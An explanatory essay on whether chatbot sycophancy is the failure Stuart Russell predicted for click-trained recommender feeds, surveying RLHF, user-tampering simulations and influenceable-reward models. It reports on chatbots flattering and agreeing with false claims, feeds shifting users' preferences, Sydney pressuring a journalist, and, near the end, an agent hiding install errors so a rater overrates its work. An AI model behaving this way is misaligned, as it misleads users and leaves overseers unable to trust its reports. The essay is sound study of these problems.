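# Chatbot flattery and Stuart Russell's warning about recommender systems

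## How feeds and chatbots learn from people's reactions

A recommender system is software that chooses which posts, videos or products each user sees. A chatbot is a program that answers people in ordinary language using a language model, a neural network that generates text. Companies train both partly on how people react to them. If someone clicks on a post about kitchen renovation in a social media feed, the click counts in favour of that post and similar ones, and the feed shows more of them. If someone presses the thumbs-up button under a chatbot's answer, the company can use that rating in the next round of training, which makes similar answers more likely.

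Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argued in *Human Compatible* (2019) that a feed rewarded for clicks will learn to change its users so that they click more predictably. Chatbots trained on human approval have since turned out to flatter the people who judge them and to agree with those people's mistakes. Is this the failure Russell described? Would his proposed remedy, a machine that is uncertain what people want and treats their behaviour as evidence, prevent flattery or only move the problem elsewhere?

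Much depends on what exactly training rewards, and over what stretch of time.

### Policy, reward and horizon

The terms *policy* and *reward* come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error. A policy is the rule a system learns in training for choosing its next action or answer. The reward is the number the system is trained to increase. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a thermostat that can turn a heater on or off and earns one point whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F. At first it switches at random and the temperature swings wildly. After many rounds it learns to turn the heater on when the room is cold and off when it is warm.

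In a feed the points come from people. X, the social network, released an updated version of the code behind its "For You" feed in May 2026. For each candidate post a model predicts how likely this particular user is to like it, reply to it, click on it, report it and so on. The post's score is a weighted sum of those probabilities:

$$\text{score} = \sum_i w_i \, P(\text{action}_i)$$

Likes and shares have positive weights, blocks, mutes and reports have negative ones, and the posts with the highest scores go to the top. Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system* describes a similar process, in which the software narrows the available posts to about 500, predicts reactions such as whether the user will click or scroll past, and sorts the posts by the result. Strictly speaking, this kind of feed learns to predict reactions and then ranks posts by its predictions, so the score stands in for the reward.

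In 2011, YouTube learned that clicks are a rough guide to what viewers value. Someone looking for footage of a Wimbledon match could click on one promising thumbnail after another and find people in their bedrooms talking about the match. In 2012 the company added watch time to its signals, and views immediately fell by 20 per cent. But people also stay up late watching videos they later regret watching, so YouTube began asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars. Not everyone answers, so a model trained on the ratings YouTube receives predicts the missing ones.

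The *horizon* is how many future steps of reward training takes into account when it judges an action. Suppose a feed can open with a celebrity quiz or a woodworking tutorial. The user clicks on the quiz with probability 0.6 and on the tutorial with probability 0.5. After the quiz the user is bored and clicks on the next item with probability only 0.2; after the tutorial, with probability 0.5. With a horizon of one step the quiz wins, 0.6 to 0.5. With a horizon of two steps the tutorial wins, 1.0 to 0.8. Engineers usually shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so that the quantity to maximise is

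$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

and in this example the tutorial comes out ahead whenever γ is above one third. What the first item does to the user's mood has no place in the one-step calculation. In the two-step calculation it settles the matter.

For a long time, most feeds were one-step systems. *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (Ie, Jain and colleagues, 2019) reported that practical recommenders largely predicted the immediate response and ignored the effect on later behaviour, an approach usually called "myopic". The paper's method estimated each item's longer-term value, and in a live experiment on YouTube it produced more engagement than the myopic system. *RecoMind* (2025) reports a similar comparison on a video platform, with 40 million users. The many-step policy raised the number of videos watched by 8.85 per cent and the number of "long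 watches" by 15.81 per cent. Because a long watch was anything of ten seconds or more, the result is weak evidence that viewers were happier, though it is good evidence that they watched more.

*Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) describes the most recent example, a system in regular use at Pinterest. The system credits a recommended image with the saves, downloads and screenshots that follow it, with the credit shrinking at each step until the session ends. Pinterest ultimately wants people to come back over the following weeks, but return visits are too rare and come too late to serve as a training signal, and nobody can tell which recommendation caused them. The system uses behaviour within the session instead, because it correlates with return visits. Users with longer sessions, for example, tend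 to come back a couple of hours sooner. In both *RecoMind* and the Pinterest system, "long-term" optimisation is therefore based mostly on what happens within one session.

### From comparisons to a chatbot

A newly built language model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains it to produce answers that people, or a model of their judgements, rate highly. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the method that OpenAI then used, with small changes, for ChatGPT.

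Forty contractors first wrote good answers to prompts, and the language model GPT-3 learned to imitate those answers, using about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. People are bad at scoring an answer out of a hundred but much better at choosing between two, and any ranking can be broken down into pairs.

From the pairs the researchers fitted a *reward model*: a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and predicts which answers people will prefer, by giving each one a score r. The link between scores and choices is a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model. The probability that a person prefers answer y to answer y' is

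$$P(y \text{ preferred to } y') = \sigma\big(r(y) - r(y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}}$$

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50 per cent probability of being chosen. A lead of one point raises the probability to 73 per cent, and a lead of three points raises it to 95 per cent. Only the difference matters, so a score has no meaning by itself. Fitting means adjusting the network to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. The formula does not include people's reasons for choosing, so an answer's score r goes up whether raters pick it because it is correct, because it is long or because it is kind to them.

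In the last step the language model writes answers to a fresh set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the language model towards the answers with high scores. Left alone, this process goes wrong. The reward model is only an approximation, and sufficiently hard optimisation turns up answers that score well and that no person would choose. A penalty therefore keeps the language model near its starting point. In Lambert's notation the whole objective is

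$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here x is the prompt, π is the policy being trained, π_ref is the model it started from, and KL (the Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how far π's probabilities have moved from π_ref's. A larger β keeps π closer to π_ref, even when moving further away would increase the reward.

The exact solution shows most clearly how much β matters. The best policy multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's reward, and rescales so that the total is one. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses this solution to derive the conditions under which training increases flattery. For example, a model might know only two answers to a prompt, a bulleted list and a plain paragraph, and give each half the time. If raters prefer the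 list 60 per cent of the time, the gap in reward is about 0.41. With β = 1, the trained model gives the list 60 per cent of the time, matching the raters' preference, but with β = 0.1 it gives the list 98 per cent of the time.

The method worked very well, judged by what raters liked. The contractors preferred the answers of a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters (adjustable numbers in the network) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. RLHF is now one of several training stages. Lambert lists it alongside imitation of good examples and reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics problems, where the training doesn't depend on human approval.

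Standard RLHF has a horizon of one step. The model answers a prompt from a dataset, the reward model scores the answer, and the episode ends. The answer doesn't affect the next prompt. Lambert notes that developers can also treat a conversation of several turns as one longer episode, but the calculation in the usual set-up leaves out the bored user after the quiz.

### Raters and users

The people who compared answers for Ouyang and colleagues were paid contractors, not users of the product. A contractor reads a conversation that a stranger started, follows instructions about what counts as a good answer, and never has to act on the advice, while a user may have a real tax return to file or a real quarrel with a sister. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their procedure fitted the model to the stated preferences of these contractors and of the researchers, not to "human values" in any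 broader sense.

One response is to train chatbots directly on users' reactions, as Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) did at Meta in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*. They argued that experts following guidelines do not share the priorities of everyday users. Users of Meta's chatbot can attach a heart to an answer, and do so for about one message in a thousand. The researchers trained a reward model to predict the hearts and added it, at different weights, to two existing reward models for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, the lower weight raised the rate of hearts by 9.7 per cent and the higher weight raised it by 28 per cent. The chatbot's tone also grew more bubbly. Helpfulness scores, which came from a model of the expert raters, fell at both weights, and fell further at the higher one.

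The hearts don't prove that users wanted the bubbly chatbot. They clustered in a few kinds of conversation, such as companionship and personal writing, and often came as people were saying goodbye. Optimising too hard for hearts produced a model that kept closing with "Bye! Sending Love!" Users also seldom put a heart on a refusal, even where refusing is right. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of training chatbots for a consumer product, describes the same problem with the thumbs-up. People skip the button when the chatbot asks a useful clarifying question and press it after the final answer, or at the end of the conversation, where pleasantries are common. The developers decided against using predicted thumbs-ups as a direct reward and kept them as one extra score for ranking candidate answers.

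OpenAI had gone further in April 2025. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) recounts that an update to GPT-4o added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a reward signal, alongside several other changes, and that the company began withdrawing the update three days after its full release because the model had become too eager to please. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to "short-term feedback" and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That moves the signal some way towards what Pinterest does. The heart also does this in a small way, since Han and colleagues chose it partly because new users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week. Training can therefore keep a horizon of one step and still use a reward chosen for its link to people coming back.

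Often no person gives the feedback. The reward model already imitates people's judgments, much as YouTube's model fills in missing survey answers, and some developers also use a language model to make the original comparisons. These models cost less than human raters and can run continuously, but they reproduce the biases of whoever they imitate and add errors of their own.

### What counts as sycophancy

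*Sycophancy* is agreeing with, praising or deferring to a user when correcting them would be more accurate or serve them better. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues define it as seeking human approval in unwanted ways. Their tests of five chatbots from that year show three of its main forms.

The simplest form of flattery is agreeing with a false claim. When the user hesitantly suggested a wrong answer to a factual question, accuracy fell by up to 27 per cent, depending on the model. When the user credited a famous poem to the wrong poet, the chatbots often discussed it under the wrong name, although each could identify the real author if asked. Another form is abandoning a right answer under pressure. When the researchers responded to correct answers with "Are you sure?", one model, Claude 1.3, wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98 per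 cent of questions. The chatbots also gave unearned praise, commenting more warmly on the same argument or poem if the user claimed to have written it and less warmly if the user said they disliked it.

Sycophancy can also include endorsing bad conduct. Shapira and colleagues mention this, as uncritical moral endorsement, among the broader uses of the word. For example, a user might describe reading a partner's private messages, and the chatbot might praise them for protecting their peace of mind. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update includes similar behaviour, such as fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions.

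A chatbot should agree with a user who writes that Canberra is the capital of Australia, and it should change a wrong answer when a user doubts it. Shapira and colleagues therefore define sycophancy as agreement with false views. They let A(x, y), a number from 0 to 1, measure how strongly an answer y endorses the view expressed in a prompt x, whether or not the view is true. The sycophancy of a policy is the average of A over prompts in which the user's view is false. They also exclude plain ignorance. A chatbot that names Sydney as the capital when nobody has suggested it is mistaken but not sycophantic, so a good test uses the same question twice, once with the user's opinion and once without, and compares the answers.

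The comparison is less conclusive for praise and moral advice, which have no answer key. A gentle comment on a poem can help a beginner learn but mislead someone who is about to pay for a print run. Telling these cases apart requires knowing what the person needs from the answer, and a thumbs-up gives little information about that.

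## Russell's argument that a feed rewarded for clicks will change its users

In *Human Compatible*, Russell argues that the way for a feed to get the most clicks is "to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", rather than to show people what they already like. A feed can keep supplying a predictable person with items that person will click on. Russell adds that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, so the feed learns to move its users towards the extremes, although nobody at the company intends this. He says the consequences include the resurgence of fascism and potentially the end of the European Union and NATO.

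### The premises

The argument starts from the claim that companies reward feeds for clicks. Most feeds also count likes, shares or watch time, but the reasoning works for any reaction that software can record.

Next, Russell treats the user's mind as part of the feed's environment. In reinforcement learning, the environment is everything outside the system that responds to its actions and determines its later rewards. A chess program's environment is the board and the opponent, while a feed's includes the person looking at the screen. If Tuesday's posts affect what that person clicks on Wednesday, then choosing Tuesday's posts partly determines what the user will be like on Wednesday. This follows from the definition, but how much posts change people is an empirical question.

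The premise that predictable users click more is mostly mathematical. Suppose a feed has one football story and one cookery story and can show only one of them. Someone who clicks on football 90 per cent of the time and cookery 10 per cent of the time gives the feed a 90 per cent chance of a click. Someone who clicks on each half the time gives it only a 50 per cent chance, whichever story it shows. But predictability raises the reward only when the user strongly and reliably likes something the feed can show, because a person who ignores everything is also perfectly predictable and never clicks.

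The political conclusion depends on the empirical claim that people with extreme views have especially predictable preferences. If people interested in baking were the most predictable clickers, the same reasoning would imply that feeds make users more interested in baking.

The conclusion that the feed learns to change its users follows mathematically if the system maximises clicks over a long enough period and has enough practice to discover which sequences of posts work. Whether real feeds meet these conditions is again an empirical question.

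Russell explained the role of time in a podcast for the World Economic Forum, recorded soon after he gave the BBC's Reith Lectures in 2021. He said the algorithm represents a person only as a click history, perhaps the last thousand items shown and which ones the person clicked on. It uses that history to choose the next item, and training adjusts how it chooses to raise the long-term rate of clicking. The result, according to Russell, is "a chain of content that turns them into somebody else" through hundreds of small nudges a day.

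Russell was more cautious about the evidence in the podcast than in the book. The companies keep the relevant data to themselves, and Russell called what outsiders could analyse "suggestive" but "not conclusive". Russell said that algorithms have learned to manipulate people, "at least according to the mathematical models that we built". Russell also described an industry of clickbait and disinformation that had arisen to exploit the algorithms. This makes the claim about manipulation harder to test, since publishers who chase clicks could polarise an audience even if the feed only matched people's tastes.

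### When nudging pays

An example with invented numbers shows how the argument depends on time. If a feed shows items that match the user's present tastes, the user clicks on half of them. If it instead spends ten rounds nudging the user towards a new interest, the user clicks on only 30 per cent of the items during those rounds, but on 90 per cent of the items shown afterwards.

Over T rounds, matching brings 0.5T clicks on average. If T is at least ten, nudging brings

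$$10 \times 0.3 + 0.9\,(T - 10) = 0.9\,T - 6$$

Nudging therefore yields more clicks than matching once there are more than 15 rounds. At exactly 15 rounds both yield 7.5 clicks, and over 30 rounds nudging yields 21 to matching's 15. A system that looks only one round ahead compares 0.5 clicks for matching with 0.3 for nudging and shows a matching item. It faces the same comparison in the next round, so it never nudges.

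With a discount factor γ and no fixed end, nudging wins if

$$0.3\,(1 - \gamma^{10}) + 0.9\,\gamma^{10} > 0.5$$

which means that γ must be above roughly 0.9.

The example uses numbers that favour nudging. The feed loses two clicks over the ten rounds, and how soon it recovers them depends on how much the user changes. If the user ends up clicking 55 per cent of the time instead of 90, nudging needs more than 50 rounds to come out ahead. If it works fully on one user in ten and doesn't change the other nine, it needs more than 60. Changing people is hard, while showing them what they already like gets clicks at once, so in practice the gain from nudging could be too small for a learning system to detect among the random variation in clicks, a possibility Russell's argument doesn't rule out.

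### Simulated feeds that learn to influence

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, tested whether a standard learning algorithm would discover such a strategy by itself. They define a feed as exploiting "user tampering" if, in at least one situation, its recommendation differs from the one the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on preferences. The definition compares two policies, so it doesn't require deciding what the algorithm is trying to do.

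In their simulation, a feed recommends 30 political articles in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. There are five users, including a "strong left" user who at first clicks on 40 per cent of left-wing articles and 10 per cent of the others. Seeing an article from the opposing side makes a left-wing or right-wing user more likely, on average, to click on articles from their own side, up to a ceiling of 75 per cent. The researchers based this rule on studies in which exposure to opposing views on social media increased polarisation. The feed learns by Q-learning, a method that estimates how many clicks each choice will eventually lead to.

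The trained feed treated left-wing users in three stages. For roughly the first quarter of the session it recommended centrist and left-wing articles, which revealed the user's type. In the second quarter it recommended mostly right-wing articles, although these users rarely clicked on them. In the second half it recommended left-wing articles, which these users now liked much more. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and it used the same stages on simulated users that were not in its training. The centrist user got mostly centrist articles throughout, because the polarisation rule didn't apply to centrists and the feed couldn't gain clicks by trying to polarise them.

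Kasirzadeh and Evans programmed the rule that made the three stages increase clicks, but not the stages themselves. The gain was small. A crude alternative, which recommended at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with whichever source had the best record, got a similar number of clicks, though it may have polarised a few users by accident. The researchers found this worrying, since training kept arriving at the polarising policy when a safer one was nearly as good. A more reassuring interpretation is that a real feed, with millions of items and noisy clicks, isn't guaranteed to find the polarising policy. The researchers had chosen a simple version of Q-learning because, with enough practice, it provably converges on the best policy, however small its advantage.

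Russell co-authored a more elaborate model in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022). The model represents a user's preferences at time t as a list of numbers, the vector u_t, and an item as another vector, x_t. Multiplying the two together gives the user's engagement with the item. The user is more likely to choose the more engaging items from the selection the feed offers. The user's preferences then change according to a rule adapted from economics, in which people drift towards tastes that suit what they expect to find, while keeping some attachment to their present ones. For example, someone who expects the feed to be full of crime dramas has a reason to start liking them.

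To keep the results readable, the researchers placed preferences on a circle and started all users near the same point. They made users' choices less random in two regions of the circle, so they assumed the link between predictability and engagement. A feed trained for long-term engagement moved users away from their starting point and concentrated them in one region. A feed trained only for immediate engagement pushed them the same way, but less strongly.

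Carroll and colleagues didn't try to define a good change of preferences. Instead they chose two reference paths that they considered reasonably safe. In one, the user's preferences stay as they were at the start. In the other, they develop as they would if the feed made random recommendations, which the researchers call the "natural" shift. The distance from a safe path is

$$D = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[\,x_t \cdot u_t - x_t \cdot u_t^{\text{safe}}\,\big]$$

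Here x_t is the item the user chose, u_t is the user's preferences under the feed, and u_t^safe is the preferences the user would have had on the safe path. D is large when people enjoy what they choose but would not have enjoyed it with their safe-path preferences. The researchers then trained more feeds on a reward that gave equal weight to present engagement and to engagement measured by users' preferences on each of the two safe paths. The table gives the total engagement for each feed, measured in all three ways.

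| Feed | By current preferences | By initial preferences | By "natural" preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Immediate engagement, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon feed scored much higher than the others on ordinary engagement. But the items its users chose had zero or negative value when judged by the preferences those users would otherwise have had. Adding the penalty largely corrected this, but reduced the long-horizon feed's engagement by about 30 per cent. The paper calls the loss slight, though a company that sells advertising might disagree. The penalised feed also has the highest total across the three columns, but it was trained to maximise that total, so this is not independent evidence that its users were better off.

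A real company can't observe preferences directly, so the researchers trained a neural network on 7,500 simulated click histories to infer users' preferences and predict how feeds not yet deployed would change them. This required an assumption about how preferences lead to choices. When the researchers trained feeds on these predicted users, the network greatly overestimated the total for the feed without a penalty, predicting 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36. But it still scored the penalised feed much higher.

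The safe paths also exclude changes that people would welcome. A user who discovers chess through a feed and comes to love it has left both paths. Kasirzadeh and Evans describe a related problem with rewarding a feed based on a fixed model of the user's preferences. If someone becomes interested in politics for their own reasons, the feed will keep withholding political articles. Carroll and colleagues accept that their method will penalise some harmless feeds.

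### Feeds trained for the next click

In the World Economic Forum podcast, Russell said that the algorithm favours long-term results simply "because of the way the algorithm is constructed". But Ie and colleagues reported in 2019 that most feeds considered only a user's immediate response, and a feed built that way never starts nudging users towards later results. So the argument, as Russell stated it, did not apply directly to most of the feeds in use when *Human Compatible* came out. Newer systems such as Pinterest's optimise further ahead, but mostly within a single session, which is probably too short to change someone's politics, though it is long enough to lead them from one picture to a related one.

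A next-click feed can still change people as a side effect, as the one in Carroll and colleagues' simulation did. Companies also repeatedly train new versions of their feeds, compare them and keep the best. This process might select for influence on users, even if each version learns only from the next click.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied this possibility in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that an algorithm causes in its own inputs, as when a feed changes its audience. They call an incentive "hidden" if a system behaves as though the incentive weren't there, and they looked for changes in training that would reveal it.

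Their simplest test of a short-sighted learner is a game it plays against its own previous move. Cooperating loses the learner half a point now but gains it a full point in the next round. A learner that always cooperates averages zero points per round, and one that always defects averages minus half a point, but defecting always scores higher in the present round. Learners trained only on the present round should therefore defect, and ordinary ones nearly always did.

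The researchers then trained many such learners side by side using population-based training, which regularly replaces the worst-performing fifth of the learners with copies of the best fifth. The rewards stayed the same, and each learner still counted only the present round. Yet in large populations the learners often cooperated. Those that happened to cooperate earned the delayed points, so they scored well and the method copied them.

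Even without this selection, a horizon of one step did not always produce short-sighted behaviour. In three of five runs, a Q-learning system that ignored all future reward ended up cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time. A learner that usually repeats its last move will mostly receive the reward for past cooperation while it is cooperating again, so it credits the present move with points that the previous move earned.

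Krueger and colleagues also built a simulated news feed. Whenever the feed puts a topic at the top for one type of user, that type becomes more interested in it, and users who like what they see come back more often. The feed is a small neural network trained to predict clicks. The researchers compared feeds trained alone with populations of 20 feeds that competed on accuracy every ten steps. With competition, accuracy rose faster, users' interests drifted faster and further, and the mix of users changed faster. At the same level of accuracy, competing feeds caused more change than feeds trained alone when accuracy was above 60 per cent, and less when it was below.

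The audience typically shrank to a single type of user within a few hundred steps. A feed can therefore become more accurate by losing the people it predicts badly, without changing anyone's mind. In a company's figures, this could look much like the changes of mind that Russell's argument is about.

These simulations make very different assumptions about psychology. In this one, seeing a topic always makes people like it more. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's, seeing the other side's articles makes people more attached to their own side, and in Carroll and colleagues', people adapt to what they expect to find. In each case the researchers built in a way of changing users that would raise the system's reward, and training or selection produced systems that used it. Experiments on real platforms are needed to test whether changing real people would raise reward as much.

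The invented numbers from earlier show how selection could work at a company. Suppose it trains two versions of a feed for the next click, and through some quirk of training, one of them nudges its users. In a test of five rounds, the nudging version gets 1.5 clicks per user and the other gets 2.5, so the company drops the nudging version. In a test of 30 rounds, the nudging version gets 21 and the other gets 15, so the company keeps the nudging version. Longer tests are better at exposing clickbait that users soon tire of, but they can also favour a feed that influences its users.

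For this to happen, the same users have to stay with the same version throughout the test, and the versions' effects on people must differ enough to show up in the data. Choosing between a few versions every few weeks is also much weaker selection than replacing a fifth of a population every ten steps. If a company retrains a single feed on last week's clicks, the feed adapts to its users as they now are and changes can accumulate, but there is no selection for the changes that bring in more clicks. Repeated retraining can select for influence in principle, but we can't tell from the simulations how strong the effect would be at a real company.

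Krueger and colleagues tested a possible remedy, which they call context swapping. They rotated the learners through several copies of the environment, so that if a learner gave up points to gain more later, a competitor received the later gains. This removed most of the unwanted behaviour in the cooperation game but did not work well in the simulated news feed.

### Russell on chatbots

Russell's main statements about chatbots date from 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT. *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* (2023), prepared for a US Senate subcommittee, describes RLHF as a way to reduce, but not eliminate, a chatbot's racist remarks and dangerous advice. In another World Economic Forum podcast that year, Russell compared the method to saying "Bad Dog" and hoping the dog eventually behaves.

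Russell worried that language models could acquire goals of their own at an earlier stage of training, when they learn to imitate human writing. People write to win elections, sell products or persuade someone to marry them, and a model that imitates their writing may pick up those goals too. His example was "Sydney", a version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which spent pages urging the journalist Kevin Roose to leave his wife, even after Roose tried to change the subject to garden rakes.

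Goals acquired in this way need not be consistent. Russell told the senators that a chatbot might try to persuade one user that global warming is a serious threat and another that it is a hoax, depending on how each conversation had gone. A sycophantic chatbot could produce the same two conversations because agreeing with what each user already believes earns approval, whereas Russell's explanation is imitation.

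Russell also said in the World Economic Forum podcast that language models of the time probably had difficulty with long-term planning, and that deliberate misuse was a more immediate worry. For example, someone could have a model read a million people's social media pages and write each of them an article designed to weaken their support for Ukraine. More recently, in NDTV's *I Don't Want AI Systems To Convince My Children To Die By Suicide*, he said that AI systems had already persuaded some children to kill themselves, and that those responsible should pay compensation.

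Krueger and colleagues connected the argument about feeds to human feedback two years before ChatGPT appeared. They pointed out that when training depends on people's judgements, a system can improve its results by changing people's preferences to ones that are easier to satisfy.

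## The case that flattery from chatbots is the same failure

In Russell's warning, a feed gets more clicks by changing the person who clicks. A chatbot trained on approval can get more of it by influencing the person who approves, for example by praising a weak poem or stating a guess as a fact. These can be seen as the same failure because in both cases the reward comes from a person's reaction to the system's output. The output can raise the reward by changing the person's mood, beliefs or tastes before they react, as well as by being a useful post or a correct answer, and training reinforces both in the same way.

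*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) treated social media, advertising and chatbots together, as places where software might manipulate people without its designers intending it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024), which Russell co-wrote, modeled the shared cause mathematically. It lists both sycophantic chatbots and clickbait in feeds as cases of undesirable influence that fit its model.

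### A person whose judgement can change

The same action can please a person on Monday and annoy them on Friday, so Carroll and colleagues include the person's state of mind in the problem. They call this state θ, and it covers anything inside the person that affects their ratings, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. At each step the machine acts, which may change both the outside situation and θ. R_θ(s, a, s′) is the rating that a person in state θ would give to action a, which turns situation s into situation s′.

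Someone then has to choose which of a person's states of mind to use for the rating. In one of the paper's examples, Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to disregard that and help her order fast food. The earlier Alice would rate the delivery badly but the later Alice would rate it well, so an instruction to maximise Alice's satisfaction is incomplete until it specifies which Alice to satisfy.

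Under the *real-time* objective, each action gets the rating of the person as they are at that moment:

$$U_{\text{real-time}} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

Here H is the horizon. Carroll and colleagues match this objective to recommenders that maximise total engagement over many steps. Such a recommender can get more clicks on Wednesday by changing a user's tastes on Tuesday, because clicks depend on the user's tastes at the time.

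Under the *final* objective, the person as they are at the end rates everything that came before:

$$U_{\text{final}} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_H}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

The paper matches this case to RLHF because a rater reads a whole answer before judging it. Each step is a token, the word or piece of a word that a language model produces at one time. By the time the rater compares two answers, a compliment in the opening line has already affected their state of mind. On this account, flattery, an air of authority and the omission of awkward facts are all ways of putting raters in a state of mind in which they approve.

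Whether a machine has influenced someone depends on what would have happened otherwise. The paper's baseline is the course that θ would take if the machine did nothing. An objective creates an *influence incentive* when every policy that is best by that objective makes θ take a different course:

$$P(\theta_0, \dots, \theta_{H-1} \mid \pi^*) \neq P(\theta_0, \dots, \theta_{H-1} \mid \pi_{\text{nothing}}) \quad \text{for every best policy } \pi^*$$

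This covers accidental side effects as well as anything that looks like a plan. It also covers good influence. For example, a maths tutor rewarded for a pupil's later test results has an influence incentive that most parents would welcome.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

The paper's main example concerns a man called Bob and a system that can either show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. Seeing the theories turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist. If the system does nothing, he goes back to his ordinary self. Bob's ratings depend on which of the two he is:

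| | System shows a conspiracy theory | System does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bob | −100 | 10 |
| Bob the conspiracy theorist | 100 | −100 |

Suppose the system shows Bob a theory at every step. It loses 100 points at the first step, while Bob still has his old opinions, and gains 100 at each later one. Under the real-time objective the total over H steps is

$$-100 + 100\,(H-1) = 100\,(H-2)$$

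Leaving Bob alone earns 10 per step, for a total of 20 over two steps and 30 over three. Influencing him earns a total of 0 over two steps and 100 over three, and the gap widens from there. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for a person who has two possible states and cannot return to the first after leaving it. If the average rating per step is higher after the change than it could be without the change, influence earns the higher total once the horizon is long enough.

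Under the final objective, changing Bob's preferences raises the system's score in a single step. The system shows Bob a conspiracy theory, and he becomes a conspiracy theorist. He then gives the theory 100 points, whereas leaving him alone would have earned 10. The initial loss isn't counted because Bob rates the theory according to his new preferences.

Russell's argument can apply to chatbots even though standard RLHF looks only one step ahead. Looking one step ahead protects a next-click feed because its reward depends on the user as he was when the post arrived, so changing him could only raise later rewards. A chatbot's reward comes from a rater who has already read the answer, so it can gain immediately from changing the rater.

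Bob's numbers are invented, and one could object that he should rate the first theory at minus 10,000 if he really dreads becoming a conspiracy theorist. The paper's answer is that the converted Bob could then raise his own ratings in reply, and neither version of Bob would have a reason to stop.

Feeds and flattering chatbots share this structure with an AI personal trainer whose influence may be welcome, which makes it harder to call the similarity a shared failure. Suppose the trainer can nudge Diana to work out when she is tired and scrolling on the couch. She rates the nudge at −100 while tired, but once energised she rates nudges at 100 and is glad of them. Carroll and colleagues point out that her case is mathematically identical to Bob's. Their model can be used to identify situations in which changing a person increases reward, but somebody still has to judge whether the change is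 bad.

RLHF also fits the final objective less neatly than feeds fit the real-time one, as the authors acknowledge. The match assumes that raters start every answer in the same state, change as they read, and then reset before the next answer. The authors admit that this stretches the idea of a preference change, since the change is in the rater's view of the answer in front of them. If a step is a whole reply instead of a token, standard RLHF becomes a one-step objective, and the paper lists Ouyang and colleagues' method under both descriptions.

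A chatbot trained to collect as many thumbs-ups as possible over a long conversation would fit much more closely. Each rating would come from the user as shaped by the conversation so far, so the chatbot would be optimizing exactly the real-time objective. As of 2024, the authors did not know of this being a common practice.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

A rater's beliefs are probably easier to change than their preferences, because raters rarely see everything a system has done. A chatbot may search the web, run commands or read long documents, and the user sees only the reply. In *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), another paper Russell co-wrote, Lang, Foote and colleagues worked out what RLHF learns in that situation.

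In their model a sequence of events s has a true value G(s) to the rater. The rater doesn't see s itself, only some observation o(s), such as a log file. From the observation the rater forms a belief B about what may have happened, and prefers whichever sequence has the higher expected value under that belief. RLHF takes these preferences at face value, so the value it recovers is

$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B\big(s' \mid o(s)\big)\, G(s')$$

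Training maximises how good a sequence looks to the rater (G_obs), which can differ from how good it is (G). The rater overestimates a sequence by G_obs − G when it looks better than it is, and underestimates it by G − G_obs when it looks worse.

Lang and colleagues define two ways a policy can go wrong compared with a reference policy, usually the one that is truly best. In *deceptive inflation*, the rater overestimates the policy's results by more, on average, than the reference policy's, and the policy looks better as a result. In *overjustification*, the rater underestimates the policy's results by less than the reference policy's, but the results themselves are worse. Lang and colleagues give the example of a PhD student who has an hour a week with an advisor. The student could describe last week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest of the time on what to do next. If they spend the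 whole hour on last week's work, the advisor is better informed but the student is worse off.

In one of the paper's examples of deceptive inflation, an AI agent installs software and can add a short instruction that hides error messages. If the second package doesn't appear in the log, the rater can't tell whether the agent skipped it or tried to install it, failed and hid the error.

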